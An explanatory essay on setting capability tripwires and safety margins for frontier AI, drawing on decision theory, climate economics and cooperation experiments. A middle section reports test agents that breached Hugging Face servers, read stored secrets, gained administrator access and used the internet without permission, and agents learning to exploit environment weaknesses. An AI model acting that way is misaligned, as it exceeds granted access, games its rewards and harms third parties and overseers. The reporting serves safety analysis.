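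| Constant monitoring | OpenAI's research and testing | About 20% of the computing monitored |
| A block on a whole subject | Fable 5 and biology | Almost all biology questions went to a weaker model until August |
| A pause in some training | OpenAI, summer 2026 | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run |
| Withdrawal of a model | Fable 5, June 2026 | No access for anyone for 19 days |

Suppose a classifier costs a developer 1 unit a month and a full pause costs 60. Switching on the classifier a year too soon costs 12 units, the same as six days of an unnecessary pause. The developer can therefore set the classifier's tripwire low, where it will probably trigger early, and reserve the pause for a higher level with better evidence. Outsiders also don't have to do anything when the classifier is switched on, and nobody in the company has much reason to deny that the model has reached the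 classifier's tripwire.

The early response still has to work against the threat. A classifier that blocks questions about pathogens won't stop a model from breaking out of a test. A response that is mild on average can also be harsh for a few people, as biologists found with Fable 5. Developers can reduce that harm by checking who the users are. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, and organisations doing security or biomedical work can apply to use Mythos.

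## What does triggering too late cost?

The US government and Anthropic cut off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and users got it back 19 days later. A developer that triggers too early can relax the safeguards once it learns more, but one that triggers too late may be unable to undo what happened before the safeguards started.

### Harm that nobody can undo

A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it within hours, but it can't withdraw weights that have been published or stolen. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the company's classifiers and train it to stop refusing requests. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) for the second time to do more safety tests. Somatirtha described such a release as irreversible in *OpenAI Pulls Brakes on Open-Weight AI Model*.

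A stolen copy can also become more dangerous over time. Suppose a thief takes a model that today's best tools can push to level 60 on the invented scale, with the danger line at 70. If better tools add 12 levels over the next two years, the copy crosses the line. The developer could respond to the new tools by adding safeguards to a hosted model, but not to a stolen copy. The tripwire for securing weights therefore needs a larger margin than the tripwire for a classifier, to allow for tools that don't exist yet.

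Companies and legislators are trying to prevent very large harms. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is meant to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's SB 53 also covers much smaller harms, starting at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in property damage from one incident, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. At the upper end, OpenAI thinks a new pathogen could kill millions and that society would have few protections against it.

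OpenAI tracks a capability under its framework only if the resulting harm would be immediate or could not feasibly be remedied. Its thresholds therefore cover the harms for which a late response helps least. The company also accepts that it may need significant safeguards against harms that have never happened, so it can't wait for experience to show that those safeguards are necessary.

### How long safeguards take to build

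Anthropic set out its level 3 safeguards in September 2023 and switched them on in May 2025, 20 months later. The work may have taken less time, because for much of that period no model was close to needing them. OpenAI was much quicker with Astra, though it already had classifiers and monitoring to build on. It announced on 7 August 2026 that the model might be at the Critical level, and released it with stronger protections 27 days later. OpenAI said parts of its development and release were delayed by several weeks.

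Some safeguards have no known completion date. The research organisation RAND has defined security levels for model weights. Its SL5 standard requires stopping top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions. RAND judged this "currently not possible", as Anthropic noted when it revised its policy, and thought developers would probably need help from national security agencies.

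These delays set a minimum size for the margin. Let *g* be the number of levels that capability rises each month. Let *D* be the number of months between a system's passing the tripwire and the developer's finding out, and *B* the number of months the developer then needs to build the safeguards. If development continues throughout, capability will have risen by *g* × (*D* + *B*) by the time the safeguards work. The margin *M* must be larger than that:

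M > g × (D + B)

The elicitation gap and any error in the estimate of the danger line come on top.

Suppose the tripwire is at 50, the danger line is at 70 and capability rises by 2 levels a month. The developer starts a month-long round of tests every three months, so it may not learn for four months that a system has passed the tripwire. Building the safeguards takes another eight months. Capability rises by 24 levels in those 12 months, but the margin is only 20. The systems reach the danger line after ten months and operate beyond it for two months without the safeguards.

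| Growth per month | Detection | Construction | Margin must exceed | Tripwire must be below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 levels | 4 months | 1 month | 10 | 60 |
| 2 levels | 1 month | 8 months | 18 | 52 |
| 2 levels | 4 months | 8 months | 24 | 46 |
| 4 levels | 4 months | 8 months | 48 | 22 |
| 2 levels | 4 months | 20 months | 48 | 22 |

The last row uses Anthropic's 20 months. A tripwire at 22 only means that the developer should already have started building safeguards, even though systems at level 40 have done no harm. Building them costs money but doesn't inconvenience users. Once the safeguards are ready, the developer needs to allow only for detection, so it can wait to switch them on until systems reach a second tripwire just below 62.

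The developer should also use a pessimistic growth rate. In the period before Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's models improved at 2.66 times the earlier rate. The same acceleration would raise the required margin in the third row from 24 levels to 64.

A pause can replace some of this margin. If development stops as soon as the developer learns that a system has passed the tripwire, capability doesn't rise while the safeguards are being built, and the margin needs to cover only the 8 levels gained before detection. In the example, a reliable promise to pause therefore reduces the required margin by 16 levels. A developer that drops the promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026, needs a larger margin or safeguards that are closer to ready. For a safeguard that nobody knows how to build, such as RAND's highest level of security, no margin is large enough unless development stops.

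### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was still testing breached Hugging Face and did real damage. OpenAI had reduced some safeguards so that testers could see what the models could do as agents. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face.

*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) summarised OpenAI's technical report. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and gained access to credentials and some internal data. They also reached the accounts of customers at two other companies. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure.

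This harm was much smaller than the ones OpenAI's framework is designed to prevent, but the response was still late. About a month before the first formal alert, an internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the formula, *D* has to include the time people spend deciding that an alert is harmless.

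The delay may also have made the problem worse. OpenAI found that in one training run, agents had increasingly learned to exploit weaknesses in their environment when their tools were missing or broken. Some received rewards for it, which can reinforce the behaviour.

OpenAI's thresholds were also too high for this kind of accident. Its framework requires full safeguards during development when a model is rated Critical. The company gave its first Critical rating to Astra, which it says was not involved, so the models that broke into Hugging Face had not been rated Critical.

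Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and it checked each type of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks, the first time it had paused any development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It told reporters that the changes were not a reaction to Hugging Face alone, and it was also preparing for Astra, so only part of the cost and delays was due to the breach. Alabama's attorney general has also subpoenaed the company.

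A developer whose tripwire triggers late still has to pay for the safeguards, and has to build them in a hurry while its research is stopped and it deals with the harm.

OpenAI has since tried to shorten *D*. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the cannot-rule-out rule applies with a deadline, and staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI had to stop work again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It can now halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

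Other companies have had similar accidents. In the weeks after the breach, both Anthropic and Meta said their models had hacked real systems during testing.

### The case that company frameworks are overconfident

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, published a detailed criticism of the frameworks, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. In it, Collman, Rogero and Brewer give their own views, not those of the whole institute. They reviewed documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, dated December 2023 to March 2025.

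Collman and colleagues start from the size of the possible harm. Bridge builders know roughly how bad a collapse could be, and that it won't kill a billion people, but AI developers don't know the limits of what could go wrong. Collman and colleagues therefore think developers should estimate how likely they are to overlook a dangerous capability, to miss it in testing, or to find it and fail to control it. In their view, developers should then say how much risk is left and how much they would accept. None of the five companies had done this.

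The companies listed the dangers they could foresee and planned a response to each. Collman and colleagues object that such a list is neither complete nor a representative sample of all dangers. They also criticize wording that treats a company's assessment as fact. Google DeepMind, for example, described safeguards for models "reaching" a critical level, when it could apply them only to models it had *assessed* as reaching that level. A dangerous model that passes the tests gets no extra safeguards. OpenAI's 2023 framework let the company investigate and overrule a false alarm, but gave it no way to discover a danger it had missed.

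Mature industries assume they have missed some risks. Oil companies document each risk they know about, with a plan or a manager's approval, and investigate accidents and near misses to find and document risks they had not recognised. Nuclear plants have enough redundant protection that operators can often recover from several unprecedented failures. NASA frequently publishes its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the levels at which it would stop. Collman and colleagues want AI companies to publish such numbers even if they are guesses, because a 20 percent chance of disaster requires different decisions from a 0.2 percent chance.

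Some of these criticisms are out of date. OpenAI now treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, and its Frontier Governance Framework says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. But the framework doesn't state what probability the company would accept, so the main complaint still applies. The Hugging Face breach also supports that complaint, because the breach came from work OpenAI had not considered risky enough to monitor.

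An organization that publishes a risk estimate can still be overconfident, as NASA itself was. When the physicist Richard Feynman investigated the Challenger disaster of 1986, he found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The managers' figure was far too low, but Feynman could show this because they had stated it. If an AI company never states its estimate, outsiders can't test it in the same way.

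### Can developers learn from smaller harms?

Collman and colleagues acknowledge that a new industry usually needs decades of trial and error to develop sound risk management. One could reply that if small accidents come before large ones, developers can learn from the small ones, and a trigger that comes too late to prevent a minor harm may still come early enough to prevent a catastrophe. People drove mass-produced cars for more than 50 years before anyone invented the three-point seat belt. Regulators rewrote the rules for first trials in people after the drug TGN1412 injured six volunteers. In the weeks after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI improved its monitoring and isolation of its research models more than its framework had required before the breach.

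The reply works best for cyberattacks, which are common and usually repairable. It fails if the first serious accident is already a catastrophe, as the release of an engineered pathogen could be. Collman and colleagues make this point about cars, arguing that society could learn slowly because crashes were never going to end civilisation. The reply also fails if people see the warning and carry on, as OpenAI's staff did on 27 June.

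Learning from experience is hardest when harm takes years to appear. The British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported the dangers of asbestos dust in 1898. Britain introduced rules on dust in asbestos factories in 1931, but these did not cover most people who worked with asbestos elsewhere. In 1960 researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. Britain did not complete its ban until 1999, a century after Deane's report.

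Mesothelioma usually develops decades after a person breathes in asbestos fibres, so a ban can't help people who have already been exposed. In *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), the European Environment Agency cited an expected 250,000 to 400,000 deaths in the European Union over the following 35 years from past exposure to asbestos. It also cited a Dutch estimate of about 52,600 victims between 1969 and 2030 in the Netherlands, which banned asbestos in 1993. By the same estimate, a ban in 1965, when the link to mesothelioma was plausible but still disputed, would have spared about 34,000 of them.

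The theft of model weights could follow the same pattern. A stolen copy might do no visible harm for years, leaving the developer little reason to think its security had failed.

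## Given those costs, where should the tripwire go?

Suppose that every unit by which safeguards start too early costs *a*, and every unit by which they start too late costs *b*. A developer considers raising its tripwire by one small step. If the danger line lies above the tripwire, the safeguards will start a little less early, and the step saves *a*. If the danger line lies below the tripwire, the safeguards will start even later, and the step costs *b*. Write F for the probability that the danger line lies below the tripwire. Raising the tripwire pays as long as a × (1 − F) is greater than b × F, so the best position is where the two are equal:

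F = a / (a + b)

If earliness and lateness cost the same, F is one half, and the tripwire belongs at the developer's median estimate of the danger line, with no margin. If lateness costs 99 times as much, F is 1 percent, and the developer should set the tripwire at the point where it sees only a 1 percent chance that the danger line is lower.

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a vendor who has to order the day's papers before knowing how many will sell. The economist Francis Edgeworth used similar reasoning in 1888 to work out how much cash a bank should hold. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so a developer doesn't have to price a catastrophe in dollars. The developer must also estimate how likely the danger line is to be at each level, which is much harder.

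### How uncertainty sets the size of the margin

Suppose the developer's best guess for the danger line is 10, on a scale with a true zero such as effective compute. Its belief is lognormal with that median, and the standard deviation of the logarithm measures how unsure it is. If that standard deviation is 1, the developer gives about two-to-one odds that the line is between 3.7 and 27.

| Cost of lateness relative to earliness | Tripwire, log standard deviation 0.5 | Log standard deviation 1 | Log standard deviation 2 |
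| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 times | 5.3 | 2.8 | 0.77 |
| 99 times | 3.1 | 0.98 | 0.095 |
| 999 times | 2.1 | 0.45 | 0.021 |

At a cost ratio of 99, the developer with a log standard deviation of 1 needs a tenfold margin. Halving that standard deviation would reduce the margin to threefold, while doubling it would increase the margin to a hundredfold. The cost ratio matters less, since raising it from 99 to 999 only about doubles the tenfold margin. People who disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be may therefore choose more similar thresholds than people who disagree about how uncertain the danger line is.

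This is the fisheries formula with a different constant. The 95 percent confidence that ICES uses would be right if triggering too late were 19 times as bad as triggering too early.

The calculation so far leaves out test results. Suppose that levels up to 2 have proved safe. With a log standard deviation of 1, the developer had put the chance of a danger line below 2 at 5.4 percent. It can now rule that out and scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add to 100 percent. There is then a 1 percent chance that the danger line is below 2.17, so the tripwire moves up from 0.98 to 2.17, just above the highest level shown to be safe. If levels up to 5 had proved safe, the tripwire would be at 5.12.

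With a log standard deviation of 0.5, the same news moves the tripwire only from 3.13 to 3.16, because that developer already thought a danger line below 2 very unlikely. A developer with a vague belief and lopsided costs puts its tripwire almost at the edge of what it has tested, and its best guess of 10 has little effect on the placement.

The rule gives the level at which safeguards must be working. To set the tripwire, the developer still has to subtract the overshoot and the elicitation gap from that level. In this example, a developer with a vague belief about where the danger line is would have to put the tripwire below levels its models have already reached.

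Different safeguards can have different tripwires. In the earlier example, a classifier cost 1 unit a month and a full pause cost 60. Suppose that the danger line is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 100, that either safeguard would prevent the harm, and that each level of lateness costs 540 units. The classifier's tripwire should then go at 40.1 and the pause's at 46.

### When the loss comes all at once

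The cost-ratio rule assumes that being twice as late does twice the harm. That may be about right for fraud or ordinary cyberattacks. But if crossing the danger line causes a single catastrophe, crossing it by one level does as much harm as crossing it by ten.

Let each further level bring a benefit *v*, and let the catastrophe cost L. At level x, the developer hasn't yet crossed the line. The chance that it crosses in the next small step is the hazard rate h(x) multiplied by the size of the step. The hazard rate is the density of the developer's belief at x, divided by the probability that the line lies above x. The developer should go on as long as

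v > h(x) × L

In words, the benefit of the step must exceed the chance of crossing times the loss.

If the danger line is equally likely to be anywhere from level 0 to level 100, a developer that has safely reached level x has about a 1/(100 − x) chance of crossing it in the next level. Suppose a catastrophe would be as bad as losing 30 levels of progress. The expected loss from the first level is then 0.3 levels, which is less than the one level gained, so it is worth taking. The expected loss reaches one level at level 70, and the developer should stop there. If a catastrophe would be as bad as losing 200 levels, the developer shouldn't start.

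Under this belief, a developer that has passed 40 harmless levels on the invented AI scale breaks even by continuing if the harm from a catastrophe equals the value of 60 levels. Anyone who thinks a pandemic would do more harm than that should stop at 40.

### Why a clean record may not reassure

In that example, the case for going on gets weaker with every harmless level, because the line is certain to be somewhere below 100 and there are fewer levels left where it could be. At the start, the next 10 levels carry a 10 percent risk. Once the developer reaches level 50 without harm, the line must be in the remaining 50 levels, so the next 10 carry a 20 percent risk.

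The risk of each equal step depends on the belief about where the line is. An exponential belief has no upper limit and a constant hazard rate, so every step carries the same risk. With a heavy-tailed belief, which leaves a lot of probability for a very distant line, each step carries less risk than the one before. The table uses a heavy-tailed belief in which the chance that the line lies above x is 90/(90 + x).

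| Belief about the danger line | Risk of the first 10 levels | Risk of the next 10 after surviving to 50 | After surviving to 80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equally likely from 0 to 100 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Exponential, mean 95 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Heavy-tailed | 10% | 6.7% | 5.6% |

All three developers agree about the first step but draw different conclusions from the same clean record, which isn't enough to show who is right. The uniform belief gave a 50 percent chance of reaching 50 unharmed, and the heavy-tailed belief gave 64 percent. Someone who began with even odds between them should now favour the heavy-tailed one by only 56 to 44. So a developer who says that its past releases make the next one safer is relying on an assumption about how probability is spread over the possible locations of the danger line, and those releases are weak evidence for it.

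The stopping rule can also mislead a developer with a heavy-tailed belief, because the early steps are the most dangerous. Suppose a catastrophe would be as bad as losing the benefits of 120 levels. The first level then carries an expected loss of 1.33 levels, which is more than the level is worth, so a developer following the rule would stay put. But if it continued to level 90, it could expect to complete 62 levels without crossing the line, against an expected loss of 60. The developer therefore has to compare the total expected benefit and loss for each possible stopping point, and the result depends on benefits at levels nobody has reached.

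### What economists found about unknown tipping points

Economists have worked on this problem since the 1970s, mostly for natural resources. Tsur and Zemel (1994), in *Uncertainty and Irreversibility in Groundwater Resource Management*, considered an underground reservoir that becomes useless once the water falls below some level, for example because salt water gets in. A planner who knows that level should end up with the same amount of water from any starting point, but for a planner who doesn't know it, there is a range of amounts at which the best plan is to keep the amount steady.

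Inside that range, drawing the water lower is too risky, although it would be worthwhile if the planner knew where the danger began. Letting the reservoir refill wouldn't add safety, because the present level has already proved harmless. Two planners with the same beliefs and values can therefore be right to stop at different levels because they started from different levels. Tsur and Zemel found such a range for atmospheric pollution too, in *Accounting for global warming risks*. In a model of animal extinction, Tsur and Zemel (1994) showed that the range depends on the penalty for extinction and the immediate risk of it, the same two quantities on the right of the stopping rule.

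For AI, this would mean that a developer with harmless systems at level 40 need not withdraw them, even if it would have been wiser never to go past 30. It may still be right not to go on to level 41. ICES used similar reasoning when it defined its limit for fish stocks in 1998.

*Learning with Abandonment* (2018) proves that, if a process ends the moment an action exceeds an unknown limit, the best plan is to go straight to one level and stay there rather than move up in small steps. A harmless period at that level leaves the decision-maker with the same choice it had before. Small steps do help if crossing the line slightly does only slight harm, or if there are warning signs.

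*Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) adds an unknown threshold to a numerical model of the climate and the economy. The policymaker in the model learns about the threshold's location from how the climate responds in each period. Possible tipping points lowered the best level of peak warming by up to 0.5°C and raised the best carbon tax by an amount that grew over time, a moderate change compared with a tenfold margin.

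### When the harm arrives late

Tsur and Zemel's planner knows at once whether it has crossed the line. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, crossing the line triggers a catastrophe that arrives only some time later, and the planner can't observe the trigger. The Greenland ice sheet, for example, may already have passed its threshold without anybody knowing.

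They call the probability that past steps have already triggered a catastrophe the "legacy of the past". In the AI example, suppose that levels up to 40 are safe, the danger line is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 100, and developers have just jumped to 50. The chance that they have crossed the line is 10/60, or 17 percent. Suppose also that harm follows a crossing after an average of five years, with the same chance of arriving each year until it does.

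| Time at level 50 without harm | Chance that the line is already behind |
| --- | --- |
| None | 17% |
| 2 months | 16% |
| 1 year | 14% |
| 5 years | 7% |
| 10 years | 3% |

Claude Mythos Preview came about two months after Claude Opus 4.6, and at that pace the next model arrives before the last one's track record means much. *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) makes this point by comparing two paths to the same level. Survival is good evidence that the tipping point is still ahead if the rise happened long ago, but almost no evidence if it happened recently.

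The delay also removes Tsur and Zemel's reason for staying at the present level, since that level is no longer proven safe. If acting too late is 99 times as bad as acting too early, safeguards should be on whenever the chance that the danger line has already been crossed exceeds 1 percent. In the example, it takes about 15 years of harmless use for the chance to fall that low.

A planner who thinks it may have crossed the line can respond in two opposite ways, and Liski and Salanié show when each is right. If cutting back would greatly reduce the damage when the catastrophe comes, the planner should retreat and wait, then return to the old level once enough time has passed without harm. The larger the legacy, the further it should retreat. In one of their pandemic simulations, a full lockdown starts with infections at 230, then restrictions ease and infections are eventually allowed back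 to that level.

If cutting back would hardly reduce the damage, a larger legacy makes the planner less cautious, because the catastrophe is probably coming anyway and the planner takes the benefits while they last. In another simulation, infections stabilise at 50 if nothing can have been triggered yet, and at 110 if a catastrophe is certain. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism. It follows from the planner's values and involves no mistake in reasoning.

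A company that hosts its models can restrict them and help others build defences, so retreating makes sense. A company whose weights have been published or stolen can do less, and might use the fatalistic argument to justify going on. That argument works only if a further step adds little to the eventual damage, which is hard to believe of more capable AI. In Guillouet and Martimort's model, good news can also lead to caution, because a planner who has survived for a while becomes more confident that the tipping point is still ahead and so has more reason to avoid crossing it.

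Delay does favour going further in one respect, because economists give less weight to later harm. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the loss in Liski and Salanié's model falls by 13 percent if the delay averages five years and by 60 percent if it averages 50. Someone who thinks deaths in 50 years matter as much as deaths today would not apply this reduction.

### If the loss has no limit

Every rule so far works only if the loss is finite. Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that the expected loss from some dangers may not be finite, however small their probability.

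His argument starts from the spread of possible outcomes, which must be estimated from a limited number of observations. If outcomes follow a bell curve whose spread is not known exactly, the right distribution for the next outcome is a Student-t, which looks similar in the middle but has fatter tails. With five degrees of freedom (very little data), the chance of an outcome at least four units of spread below the centre is about 1 in 200, compared with about 1 in 30,000 on a bell curve with a known spread. More data thins the tails, but with any finite amount they stay fatter than a bell curve's.

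Next, Weitzman considers how much each outcome matters. An extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are. As outcomes get worse, their probability shrinks like a power of their size, while the value of an extra dollar grows exponentially. The exponential growth always outpaces the decline in probability, so society should be willing to give up an infinite amount today per unit of future consumption to guarantee a small amount of it. Weitzman calls this the dismal theorem.

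An analyst can remove the infinity by putting a floor under consumption. Weitzman derives one from the value people place on avoiding death. If that value is 100 times yearly consumption per person, the floor is about 1 percent of today's consumption. If civilisation is worth ten times as much, the floor is 0.1 percent. The result is then finite but depends heavily on the floor, which nobody knows how to choose. Weitzman accepts only strong prior knowledge that limits the total damage as a real solution.

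In the cost-ratio rule, if the loss is unlimited, *b* grows without end and the tripwire falls towards zero, unless some level has proved safe, in which case it stops there. The table uses the lognormal belief with median 10 and log standard deviation 1.

| Cost of lateness relative to earliness | Tripwire, no level proved safe | Tripwire, levels up to 2 proved safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99 times | 0.98 | 2.17 |
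| 9,999 times | 0.24 | 2.002 |
| 999,999 times | 0.086 | 2.00002 |

Even an enormous loss doesn't justify setting the tripwire below levels that are truly safe, only keeping it from going above them. But we may be wrong about which levels are safe, and with losses this large, even a small doubt about the record is enough to justify setting the tripwire below it.

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) accepted that Weitzman had made an important point about choosing distributions, but concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. Other critics pointed out that society shouldn't necessarily sacrifice everything, even if the first small sacrifice has infinite value. If society can reliably set resources aside for the future, the best amount to set aside is finite.

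Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, examined these replies. The argument that the best amount of sacrifice is finite assumes that the sacrifice is certain to work. If cutting emissions leaves a fat tail in place, the problem returns. In one of Millner's examples, damage grows with the square of the temperature, and the probability density of extreme warming is inversely proportional to that square. Expected welfare is then finite only if a standard measure of risk aversion is below 1.5, but Weitzman considered 2 plausible.

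Millner thinks a different objection succeeds. The theorem depends on a formula that makes the value of an extra dollar grow without limit as consumption approaches zero, and other reasonable formulas don't. Replacing the formula removes the infinity, but society then has to decide how bad a catastrophe would be, which no theorem can settle. Dethier similarly reads Nordhaus and Weitzman as disagreeing less about the evidence than about which possibilities should count in a political decision.

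For tripwires, the infinity matters less than how sensitive the threshold is to the assumed worst case. A developer that gets its margin from an expected loss should check how far the tripwire moves when it makes the worst case ten times worse. If the tripwire moves a lot, its position depends mostly on the number the developer chose for the worst case.

### Acting without defensible probabilities

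Many people would reject this exercise because nobody can defend a probability distribution for the danger line of an AI system. Policymakers who lack one often turn to the precautionary principle. *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2024) gives a version in which decision-makers should act cautiously unless they know the consequences of their acts.

The best argument for such a rule here is that where the tripwire should go hardly depends on the probabilities. Suppose levels up to 40 on the AI scale are safe, and being late is 99 times as bad as being early.

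| Belief about the danger line | Tripwire |
| --- | --- |
| Equally likely from 40 to 100 | 40.6 |
| Exponential, mean 95 before testing | 41.0 |
| Heavy-tailed, as above | 41.3 |
| Bell curve around 70, standard deviation 10 | 47.2 |
| Bell curve around 70, standard deviation 5 | 58.4 |

The first three beliefs lead to opposite conclusions about whether a clean record is reassuring, but the tripwires they imply are within one level of each other. A developer therefore doesn't need to choose among them and can start safeguards at the edge of what it has tested. Only someone who claims to know roughly where the danger line is can justify a tripwire well above 40, and it seems fair to ask that person for evidence.

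The main argument against the rule is that it would have led to the same choice at every earlier level. When only levels up to 5 had proved safe, someone with a uniform belief would have put the tripwire just below 6, and every level from 6 to 40 would have required safeguards that turned out to be unnecessary. If the safeguard is a pause, and nobody can learn more without moving to a higher level, the pause never ends.

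An earlier pause doesn't always give more protection. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares pauses of the same length at different dates. If safety researchers learn more from more capable models, a later pause teaches them more, and less of that knowledge goes out of date before it is needed. Suppose they learn 1.5 times as fast at the later date, and a fifth of what an earlier pause taught them would be out of date by then. The later pause leaves them with almost 1.9 times as much useful knowledge from that point on. But the earlier pause reduces the risk in the meantime, while a pause at the very end of the period comes too late to reduce it. A developer that can pause only once may do best to wait a while.

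Economists have also built a dislike of unknown probabilities into a climate model. In *Ambiguous tipping points* (2016), this raised the best carbon tax only slightly. That counts against the idea that ignorance alone justifies drastic action, at least for losses of the size in that model.

A developer's decision to release or withhold a model implies a probability of catastrophe, even if the developer never states one. Suppose a more capable model is worth $1 billion to the world, and a catastrophe would cost $500 billion. By the stopping rule, releasing it makes sense only if the chance of crossing the danger line is below 1 in 500. A developer that withholds it on grounds of cost and risk is acting as if the chance were higher. In either case, the developer can be asked to defend the number its decision implies, and a clean record alone isn't enough to defend it.

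The precautionary rule is therefore easiest to defend for safeguards that impose little burden. A long pause is too burdensome to justify solely on the grounds that we don't know where the danger line is. It also needs an argument that the next step is likely enough to cross that line.

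## Does a conservative threshold survive competition between developers?

The cost-ratio rule works for a developer that bears all the losses from acting too early or too late. A developer with competitors loses sales and slows its research by adding safeguards early, but a catastrophe would mostly harm other people. Its rivals might also cause the catastrophe despite its safeguards.

Consider a developer whose best guess for the danger line is 10, with a log standard deviation of 1. If lateness harms society 99 times as much as earliness, the tripwire belongs at 0.98. If the developer would bear only a tenth of the loss from lateness, then lateness harms it 9.9 times as much as earliness, and its own best tripwire is at 2.6. If it also thinks its restraint has only an even chance of preventing the harm, because a rival may go ahead, that tripwire rises to 3.8. The margin below its best guess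 has shrunk from about tenfold to less than threefold, although its estimate of the danger line hasn't changed.

Anthropic gives a version of this argument as its reason for rewriting its policy in 2026. It says that if one developer paused and others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the cautious developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

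### Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments

Economists have studied the same problem in climate negotiations, where each country pays for its own emission cuts and all countries share the benefit. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) turned this problem into a game for 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, without telling them it was about the climate.

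The students played in groups of ten. Each could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, the first ten at €0.10 each and the next ten at €1 each. Every chip earned each member of the group €0.05, but if the group bought too few chips, every member lost about €15. Each player also had €20 that they could not spend on chips, so that nobody would lose money overall. Before buying, the players proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

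In the simplest version, the group needed 150 chips. If everyone bought 15, each player took home €32.50, compared with €16 if nobody bought any. In other versions, after the players had paid, a computerised spinning wheel chose the size of the loss (€10 to €20), the number of chips needed (100 to 200), or both. Ten groups played each version.

| Chips needed | Loss per player | Average group pledge | Average group purchase | Groups that avoided the loss |
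| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | €15 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Groups that didn't know the threshold pledged slightly more than groups that knew it but bought about half as many chips. Sixteen of those 20 groups bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and the best of the other four had a 20 percent chance. When the players knew the threshold, 98 percent of them bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. Two of the groups that knew the threshold failed, each because one person broke a pledge.

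*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) then tested how much uncertainty it takes to destroy cooperation. The loss stayed at €15, and the threshold averaged 150 in every version.

| Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
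| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

With a range of 145 to 155, the six groups that weren't certain to succeed still had at least a 30 percent chance. With a range of 140 to 160, no group avoided the loss. The first and last rows match the 2012 results, apparently because they come from the same sessions, so the new evidence is in the middle three rows.

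### Why uncertainty about position does more damage

When the group needs exactly 150 chips and the other nine players have bought 135, the tenth player can save €1 by buying 14 instead of 15, but the group then fails and the player loses €15. Making the size of the loss uncertain changes little, because even the smallest possible loss, €10, is far more than the saving.

If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, one missing chip raises the chance of failure by only 1 percentage point. That costs each player €0.15 on average, plus the €0.05 the chip would have paid. A player who doesn't buy an expensive chip therefore saves €1 and loses €0.20. The group loses €2, so it would do best to buy all 200 chips, but each member gains by buying fewer.

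The same arithmetic shows when cooperation should break down. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of *w* chips, an expensive chip is worth 15/*w* + 0.05 euros to its buyer. That exceeds the €1 price only if *w* is below 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg correctly predicted that groups could cooperate when the range was 10 chips wide but not when it was 20.

An AI developer is in a similar situation when it is near a danger line but doesn't know exactly where the line is. It would have a strong reason of its own to stop if it knew that the next model would cause a catastrophe, but if the model adds a percentage point to a risk that rivals are also raising, the benefits of release can easily seem to outweigh the added risk.

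### How far the games apply to AI companies

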